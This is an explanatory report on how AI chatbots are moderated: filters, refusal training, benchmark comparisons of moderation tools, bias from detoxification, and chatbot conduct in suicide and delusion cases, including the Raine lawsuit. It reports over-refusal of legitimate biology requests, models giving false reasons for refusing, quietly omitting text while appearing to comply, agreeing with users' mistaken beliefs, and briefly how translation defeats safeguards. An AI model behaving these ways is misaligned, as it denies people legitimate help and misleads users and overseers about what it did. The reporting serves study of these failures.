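A filter controls which requests reach a model and which answers reach the user, but it does not change the model's weights. If the developer switches the filter off, the model will produce the same answers as before. Probes, small classifiers that Anthropic has developed to read a model's internal calculations instead of its text, also leave the weights unchanged. A probe may detect a harmful request before the model starts to answer.

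Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so every product built on the model includes the refusals. Dai and colleagues measured refusals and filtering separately by asking models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and running the same pages through OpenAI's moderation tool. In September 2025 the tool flagged 2.4% of the pages, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The tool's behaviour stayed constant during the study, even as OpenAI replaced one model with another that refused less.

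The models also refused different pages from the ones the tool flagged. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the tool's flags, including one for a page about Joe Biden's family that described a fatal car crash. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians. It frequently gave a page's length as the reason, but it repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had refused for its length. A model's stated reason is therefore not good evidence of why it refused.

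Refusals can also change without announcement. In the first week of September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. The rise came from only two pages, but when Dai and colleagues ran one of them through GPT-4.1 another 100 times, the model refused every time. They could not determine whether OpenAI had changed a policy.

Unlike a filter, refusal training changes the model itself, but it does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. It makes some answers less likely in situations that resemble the training examples. In the dialect research, for example, training on human feedback left the hidden prejudice almost unchanged. OpenAI now teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about how the rules apply, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It reports that this made the models safer in several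 respects than earlier models that did not reason. Learning a rule may help a model handle cases its training examples did not cover, but the model can still misapply the rule.

Retraining also takes longer than adjusting a filter and can alter answers on unrelated subjects. If a filter change goes wrong, the developer can reverse it.

Developers can also remove harmful text from the data before training, so that the model never learns from it. This addresses harm closer to its cause, but the filter's mistakes then affect what the model learns. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Google and DeepMind removed text that Jigsaw's classifier had marked as toxic. The classifier wrongly flagged writing about LGBT people more often than other text, so filtering removed a disproportionate amount of it. Filtering also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English. Researchers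 then used the same classifier to test the finished models, but those tests could not show what the filter had removed. Jigsaw will shut down the classifier at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the tests.

Moderation can also lead a developer to correct the model itself. When monitoring reveals harmful answers, Anthropic's safeguards staff can work with the training team to change the reward models used in later training. They can also rewrite the model's hidden instructions, which is quicker but does not change the weights. Anthropic has not published how often it chooses each remedy, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the faults caught by its filters are later fixed in the model.

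## How often moderation catches real failures, and whom it fails

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many of 68 documented chatbot failures the moderation tools available in early 2025 would have caught.

### Sixty-eight failures, replayed

Researchers at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept those in which a text chatbot had written something that could harm the organisation running it. They also required credible evidence of what both the user and the chatbot had written, which left 68 conversations. In one from 2016, a user asked Microsoft's Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that "it was made up".

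For each failure, the researchers made a corrected version by editing new chatbot answers drafted by GPT-4o and leaving the user's messages unchanged. A good moderation tool should flag the original and let the corrected version through. The researchers ran all 136 conversations through ten moderation tools. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose language models a list of ten hazards and asked them to judge each conversation.

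| Tool or model | Failures detected (of 68) | Detection rate | Corrected versions wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general model) | 61 | 90% | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general model) | 60 | 88% | 3 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (general model) | 51 | 75% | 2 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 69% | 8 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1 |
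| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 12 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8 | 12% | 0 |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw's toxicity classifier) | 7 | 10% | 0 |

OpenAI's tool never raised a false alarm, but it missed 60 of the 68 failures. LLM Guard caught 52 but also flagged more than half of the corrected versions, so a deployer could not have relied on its flags. (The "false positive rates" printed in *RealHarm* are shares of all flags, not of harmless conversations, so the counts are a better guide.)

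The general models did best, but they had some advantages. Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn up the list of hazards from the same incidents. GPT-4o had drafted the corrected answers, which may have made it easier for GPT-4o to pass them, and some of the failures were famous enough to appear in the models' training data. The general models are also slower and cost more to run, so the researchers caution against a direct comparison.

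The method also favoured some of the dedicated tools. If a tool could check only one message at a time, the researchers gave it both sides of the original conversation but only the chatbot's side of the corrected one. A tool that flagged a user's offensive question was therefore credited with catching the original and avoided a false alarm on the corrected version, even though both contained the same question.

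The margins of error are wide because the dataset contains only 68 failures. On similar failures, OpenAI's tool could plausibly detect between 6% and 22% of them, and GPT-4o between 80% and 95%. The gap between the two is far too large to be chance, but the order of the tools in the middle of the table is unreliable. The researchers say the dataset should not be used as a quantitative benchmark.

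Harmful conversations are so rare on a live service that even GPT-4o would raise mostly false alarms if it wrongly flagged harmless conversations as often as it did here. It would probably flag a smaller share of harmless conversations, because most ordinary ones do not contain the provocative user messages that remain in the corrected versions.

### Why the tools missed so many

False or invented statements made up more than a third of the incidents, and most moderation tools do not check facts. Meta's BlenderBot told a user that the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake was a terrorist. The sentence contains no insult or threat, so a tool can recognise the problem only if it has information about her. OpenAI's tool screens for content such as violence, hate and sexual material, so its 12% reflects what it covers as well as how accurate it is.

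Other harms depend on what came earlier in the conversation. The ten dedicated tools checked only single messages or, at most, the latest exchange. If a customer tells a bakery's chatbot about a nut allergy and the chatbot recommends the almond cake ten messages later, each message is harmless by itself. Similarly, no single answer stands out when a chatbot agrees a little more strongly with a user's mistaken belief each time.

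Some failures broke only the deployer's own rules. For example, a chatbot that promises a customer a free product may cost the company money, but a general filter has no rule against this. The general models could catch such cases because their list of hazards included unauthorised commitments.

### What companies did after the failures

The researchers found no public record of an operational change after 69% of the incidents. Another 19% led to a patch, and 12% led the company to shut the chatbot down. The researchers attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults.

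These figures come from public sources, so they miss repairs that companies made quietly. The incidents are also unusual because somebody had to publish the conversation, which helps explain why the main harm in 87% of them was damage to the company's reputation. The study covered only harm to the organisation running the chatbot, so it doesn't measure how badly users were affected.

### Newer tests

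More recent tests show that detection rates vary greatly with the type of harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four tools on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma each blocked at least 94% of the risky questions, though they had caught half or fewer of the failures in *RealHarm*. They blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's tool blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions and 46% of the risky ones, missing many risky questions that were indirect or used technical or clinical language.

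The two studies used different versions of the tools, but the gap is probably due mainly to the difference in tasks. The medical test measured whether a tool could recognise a dangerous request, which is what these tools are built for. In *RealHarm*, the user's request was often innocent and the chatbot's answer was the problem. A deployer whose chatbot tends to invent refund policies would learn little from a tool's score on dangerous requests.

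*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) supports the finding that general models detect more misuse than specialised tools. It covered eleven categories of harm and three families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. General models given a very simple instruction consistently beat specialised commercial tools, and none of the five tools tested was good enough for high-stakes use. The study recommends building moderation on strong general models.

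Buyers should also check who ran a comparison. *BELLS-O* (2026), a successor to that study covering 33 systems from 17 developers, notes that the company behind another index of 24 systems sells such tools itself. The company's own products rank at the top of most categories in that index. Giskard has a milder conflict of interest, since evidence that filters miss failures may help it sell testing.

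### How reducing toxicity made models worse for minority groups

An average detection rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on particular groups. Two 2021 studies showed how this happens inside a model. Both examined "detoxification", or reducing a model's tendency to produce insults, slurs and threats. The models they studied are long obsolete, but developers still use some of the methods.

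Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, such as training it further on harmless comments or using a classifier to steer its answers. They then measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words.

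One detoxification method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in "White-Aligned English" and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets found that every method reduced toxicity. But the quality of the writing suffered more when the tweet was in African American English, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

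Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels on the training data. People unfamiliar with the dialect often mislabelled it as toxic, and many of the comments that really were toxic named the minorities they attacked. The classifiers learned to treat the dialect and the names of these groups as signs of toxicity, and the models learned to avoid both. The researchers compare this to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

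Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found similar effects in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* when they filtered the training data itself. They scored a large collection of web pages with Perspective API, removed those rated too toxic, and trained new models on the rest. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models were less toxic. The original model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at text about women. Filtering also harmed predictions of African American English more than predictions of White-Aligned English.

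Automatic toxicity scores became misleading after strong detoxification. Human raters found that most of the text Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic was harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept trying to lower the score could have removed more harmless writing about gay people without making the model any less toxic.

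Newer tools may have inherited some of this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three current moderation models with a blocklist that removes any text containing certain sexual words. Such lists are known to remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the list, two of the models scored about 0.5 and Llama Guard scored 0.25. Some agreement is expected because both the list and the models should flag pornography, so these scores do not show how many of the list's mistakes the models share.

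### Eleven languages and two kinds of error

A moderation tool can fail a group by flagging its harmless speech or by missing abuse aimed at it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors happen because moderation is "lexical", meaning that tools classify a message by its words instead of by what it does.

Researchers tested five freely available systems (a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three newer moderation models) in eleven languages. The test sentences came from published sets that native speakers had written or checked. Some were harmless but looked like hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words.

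The main score was the chance that a system would rate a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful.

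Results for PolyGuard, a moderation model whose training covered all eleven languages, show how uneven the errors were.

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | PolyGuard's score | Native speakers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

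PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Its false positive rate was lowest in Hindi because it flagged fewer Hindi sentences overall. A company that published only its false positive rates would therefore make Hindi look like the language it served best.

More capable models did not close the gap. The average score in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 with a small version of the Qwen3Guard model to 0.81 with a larger one, but the score in Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

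The test used artificial sentences, and the three moderation models were designed to screen requests to chatbots, not to find hate speech. On the other hand, none of the eleven languages is among those with the least training data, on which the models may perform worse. In an earlier study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, translating unsafe requests into such languages raised their success rate against one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

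The first half of the paper's title, that harm is behavioural, remains untested. Sabadin and colleagues predict that a system that recognised harmful acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would perform well in every language and vary less between languages. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an adult stranger but innocent from an older sister planning a surprise. The experiment shows that five existing systems fall short, but they did not test one built on their principle, and suitable test sets for grooming or scams do not yet exist. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops behavioural detection, which gives them a commercial interest in the prediction. They disclose this and did not test any of the company's products.

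### The same question from different countries

A chatbot's answers also vary with the user's language and location. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study presented at a security conference in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality and other subjects, had them translated into 13 languages, and sent a selection to the models through connections in 12 countries.

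The researchers distinguished "hard" moderation, a complete refusal, from "soft" moderation, which includes evasive, incomplete or misleading answers and heavy disclaimers. Soft moderation affected 24.9% of answers in Zulu and 14.3% in German, while German had the highest rate of hard moderation, at 13.3%. The combined rate was 33.8% for Zulu, 27.6% for German and 22.4% for Portuguese. The researchers suggest that models answer more cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text, but did not test this explanation.

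Soft moderation is not necessarily a fault. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society, one model replied that it strongly disagreed and that everyone deserved respect. Many people would call that a good answer, but the researchers counted it as soft moderation because the model had declined to go along with the user. The definition also affects the totals. The team's own classifier labelled 54% of answers as soft moderation, while two general models given the same task labelled about 16%.

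The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but OpenAI and Google did not offer their models there, so the figure may partly reflect which models were available. Comparisons within a single model are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same German political statements more than 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. Some of this variation may be random, because the team sent each query only once.

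The choice of model often mattered more than the location. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54% of the German statements about sexuality, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's online service moderated 41% of the Chinese statements about religion, compared with under 2% for GPT-4o mini. The study also compared DeepSeek's online service with its downloadable model, but the abstract and the results section are inconsistent about which moderated more.

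### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. It looks much like a filter's false positive to the user, but adjusting the filter will not fix it.

*RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refused prompts about biological research, from plainly legitimate requests to riskier ones. Across all models and risk levels, 30.2% of answers were refusals, and another 15.8% complied only in part. On identical prompts, the refusal rate ranged from 0.6% for models such as DeepSeek V3.2 to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the requests designed to be legitimate.

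The useful measure is the difference between a model's refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests. A low overall rate isn't necessarily better, because a model that refuses almost nothing will also help with risky requests. A model that refuses 60% of both inconveniences legitimate scientists without singling out the dangerous requests.

How often models over-refuse depends heavily on the subject. When Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages on social issues, GPT-5 refused only about one in 80. A biologist could meet far more refusals than that while an ordinary user hardly noticed any. If developers report only one average rate, readers can't see how much over-refusal affects people who work on sensitive subjects.

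### Refusals that change over time

A single test can also go out of date without anyone noticing. To track changes, Dai and colleagues built a system that repeated their Wikipedia test about every two weeks and published the results online. It covered 421 topics, most taken from the list the Pew Research Center uses for its public opinion surveys, and also tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese.

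DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics heavily censored in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's moderation tool showed a similar rise. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than its earlier models, but it had not announced these shifts on individual topics.

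The rise coincided with heavy news coverage of the war in Gaza, and the researchers speculate that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure. The evidence for this is weak because each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise involved only a few of them, and models do not always give the same answer twice. Over the whole study, there were 173 cases (5.6% of the total) in which GPT-4.1 repeated a page on some attempts and refused on others.

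Repeating a prompt many times helps separate a real change from chance. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused a page on anti-abortion movements, but when Dai and colleagues ran the page another 100 times, the model refused it 75 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 treated pages about abortion differently, but the earlier result came from single runs, so we can't tell from it exactly when the change happened or why.

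Part of the apparent decline in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may be a change of style. Newer models increasingly avoid a request without openly refusing it, for example by leaving out parts of a text while appearing to repeat it, and the researchers did not count these answers as refusals. Users may not realize that something is missing, as they would with an open refusal.

### When one company owns the measure of toxicity

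To compare models over time, researchers need a measure that stays the same. For much of the past decade, the standard measure of toxicity was Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered for free. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. The company says that demand for a separate tool has fallen and that it will not directly help users switch to another.

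Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. It became the standard because it was free, fast and easy to use, and because Jigsaw's position as a Google subsidiary gave it credibility. Later researchers then had a further reason to use it, since their results would be comparable with those of earlier studies.

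Toxicity scores from Jigsaw's classifier were less comparable than they seemed, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a list of changes or letting researchers keep using an old version. When one team rescored a widely used set of prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, though the text was identical, so a model could have seemed safer simply because its developer tested it later. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known ranking.

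Outsiders could measure the classifier's biases but not explain them. In one comparison, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Jigsaw had not published who labelled its training data, so they could not tell whether such gaps came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published more than most of its competitors, including some of its own evidence of bias. Tools that disclose less may be just as biased.

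The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation tool is also free, but OpenAI controls it and can change the model without changing its name. Downloadable tools such as Llama Guard let researchers keep a fixed version and write their own definition of harm. But rewording that definition can change the results, and researchers rarely keep track of these changes.

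Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective that no single company owns, with numbered versions, published labelling methods and separate results for each language. Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, is a precedent. Hartmann's team has archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and has asked Jigsaw to release the models. The archive will let researchers check old results and compare new tools with Perspective, but not score new text.

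## Moderating conversations about suicide and delusion

A toxicity score describes a single piece of text. In conversations about suicide or delusion, the danger can come from a relationship that develops over weeks, in which few messages would alarm a reader on their own. Refusing is also riskier than usual. Refusing a request for malware leaves the person no worse off, but someone who writes that they want to die may have told nobody else, and a flat refusal could leave them more alone. But a chatbot that keeps answering warmly can end up agreeing with the person's despair.

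Delusions create a similar problem. A man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may take a chatbot's agreement as proof and blunt contradiction as a sign that the chatbot is part of the plot.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student from California who had died by suicide that April. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the parents' account of events, which OpenAI disputes.

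According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late autumn. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The family alleges that the chatbot sometimes expressed concern but kept the conversation going, gave him information about methods, and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to leave it.

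The lawyers count 213 times that Adam mentioned suicide and 1,275 times that ChatGPT did. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Adam's age. They say OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

The family also blames changes to the model's instructions. The complaint says that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users who brought up self-harm a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to change the subject or end the conversation. The lawyers argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. But OpenAI could also have made this change because it feared that refusals would hurt people in distress, so the wording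 alone does not establish the motive.

OpenAI answered the family's complaint in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI said he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

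Both sides' figures could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. And a recommendation that someone has ignored dozens of times is unlikely to work the next time.

### From a flag to an action

A flag has no effect unless a rule connects it to an action. By the complaint's figures, a rule that acted on scores above 50% would have applied to 181 of the 377 flagged messages over about seven months, and one that acted on scores above 90% would have applied to 23. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused other requests automatically, such as those for the full text of a copyrighted book.

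Detection sometimes failed too. An image that Adam uploaded on the day he died allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, although he had been discussing suicide for months. The classifier's weekly count of flagged messages would have been a much better warning than its score for that image. If ten flagged messages in a week from a 16-year-old's account had triggered a human review, Adam's account would have qualified for one by April.

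OpenAI has acknowledged both kinds of weakness in general terms. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, the company said that its classifier sometimes underestimated how severe a message was, so the system did not block what it should have. It also said that a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

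### Where the litigation stands

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others in February 2026 so one judge could handle them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

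One of the original 12 suits concerns delusion. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In April 2026, OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal suit over the same deaths (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October.

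A central legal question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless, but someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but it is unclear whether they will treat chatbots the same way.

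### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced its main measures in this order:

- September 2025: it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports its explanation that these models apply safety rules more consistently.
- September 2025: it added parental controls, which include quiet hours as well as alerts in "limited high-risk situations".
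- October 2025: it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, avoid affirming delusions and encourage users' relationships with other people. More than 170 mental health experts helped.
- January 2026: it began estimating users' ages from signals such as their hours of activity and topics of conversation, and giving suspected minors an under-18 version.
- August 2026: it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, hidden instructions and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. It added alerts about eating disorders and told the model not to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

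The October update retrained the model. The other measures mostly change which model or settings a user gets, or who learns about a conversation, so they depend on OpenAI recognising which users need them and when.

The newest lawsuits concern events that happened after several of these changes. A Lebanese father alleges that his 15-year-old son, who died in April 2026, asked ChatGPT that March whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

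### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. Based on the 850 million weekly users reported that December, the first two groups would number about 1.3 million and 600,000 people.

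These estimates come from automated detection, not diagnoses, and include some false positives. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably.

OpenAI also claimed that the October update had cut undesired answers by 65% to 80%, counting an answer as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's own written guides to good and bad behaviour. It measured the change in three ways, with widely differing results. The middle column below converts its published scores into falls in the failure rate. On hard cases about psychosis and mania, for example, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, or by 89%.

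| Subject | Live conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Hard cases graded by software, compared with August's GPT-5 | Hard cases graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement on every subject, though this may be partly because they compared the new model with an older one. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists often disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

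The headline figure comes from live conversations, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI reported how much the rate of bad answers fell but not the rate it started from, so readers cannot work out how many people still receive a bad answer. The company also wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and then used them to judge it.

The software-graded tests are also biased because OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). They therefore cover the old models' known weaknesses but not any new ones the update introduced. Still, all three methods point to an improvement, and the clinicians' results are good evidence that the model improved on the subjects they examined.

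### Two outside tests that reached worse verdicts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, published an apparently contradictory result in the same month. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects, and judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers and 53% of GPT-5's harmful. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October update.

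That reply matters because OpenAI's clinicians had compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5, while the Center had used the August version. GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the August version gave acceptable answers to only 27% of the hard cases about psychosis and mania. The gap the Center found also amounts to 11 answers out of 120, and some of it could be due to chance.

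A year later, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, ran a larger test through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts when ChatGPT for Teens launched, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. In October, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

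Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary, and fell below their 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, OpenAI has addressed the failure alleged in the Raine case, where months of flags led to no action, but parents could still receive no alert when a teenager reveals a plan in a first conversation.

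OpenAI objected that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The objection may be partly fair, since the test accounts were new and many real teenagers have long account histories, but it does not explain the missed crisis referrals, which depend on the chatbot's answers. The Institute receives money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial control over its results.

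### How the same chatbot can pass and fail

OpenAI's figures show how much its models improved, whereas the Institute's rating measures absolute performance. On OpenAI's hard cases, the October 2025 model gave acceptable answers to 93.3% of prompts expressing an intent to self-harm, up from 87.4%, and to 89.0% of those asking for instructions, up from 80.5%. Both of the newer scores would fall short of a 95% pass mark.

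The choice of prompts can matter just as much. The Raine complaint notes that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in a later test with several rounds of conversation. The later test also used deliberately difficult cases, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. But a company that published only the first score would have badly misled parents.

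A grader's verdict also depends on what it checks for. Suppose a girl writes that everyone would be better off without her, then asks for help with an essay. The chatbot says it is sorry she feels that way and helps with the essay. A grader checking for forbidden content, as OpenAI's software did, would probably pass this answer, but one checking whether the chatbot had told her where to get help would fail it.

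Graders can disagree even about the same sentence. OpenAI published, as an example of good care, a reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft were inserting thoughts into his mind. The reply gently told him this was impossible, offered breathing exercises, suggested a doctor or a helpline, and ended with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what frightened him most. Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for Teens for language that invites users to stay in the chat during a crisis, so its testers might have marked that ending as a fault.

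### Telling the police or the family

If a person is about to act on suicidal thoughts or a delusion, a better answer in the chat may not be enough, and the company has to decide whether to alert someone outside it.

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk. The ban only removed the attacker from the product. OpenAI later loosened its rule for referring cases to the police.

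A fair judgment of the decision depends on how many people had written similar things and never hurt anyone, even though the referral looks obvious in hindsight. OpenAI made a related argument in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

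The safety argument for telling someone is that the company may be the only one that knows of the danger. A school counsellor who read what Adam Raine allegedly wrote would have called his parents that day. Missing a real warning can lead to a death, which is far worse than the awkward conversation that may follow a false alarm. The argument is strongest for children, whose parents are already responsible for them, and for threats against other people, who have not agreed to take the risk.

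The privacy argument is that people confide in a chatbot partly because they think nobody else is listening. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop mentioning suicide and so won't be referred to help. A police visit can also frighten a person in crisis, and an alert to a parent can put a child in danger if the parent is the cause of the distress. In addition, no police force could check on over a million people a week.

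Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reported in 2025 that OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. But any system of warnings requires someone to read private conversations. Two users sued the company in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

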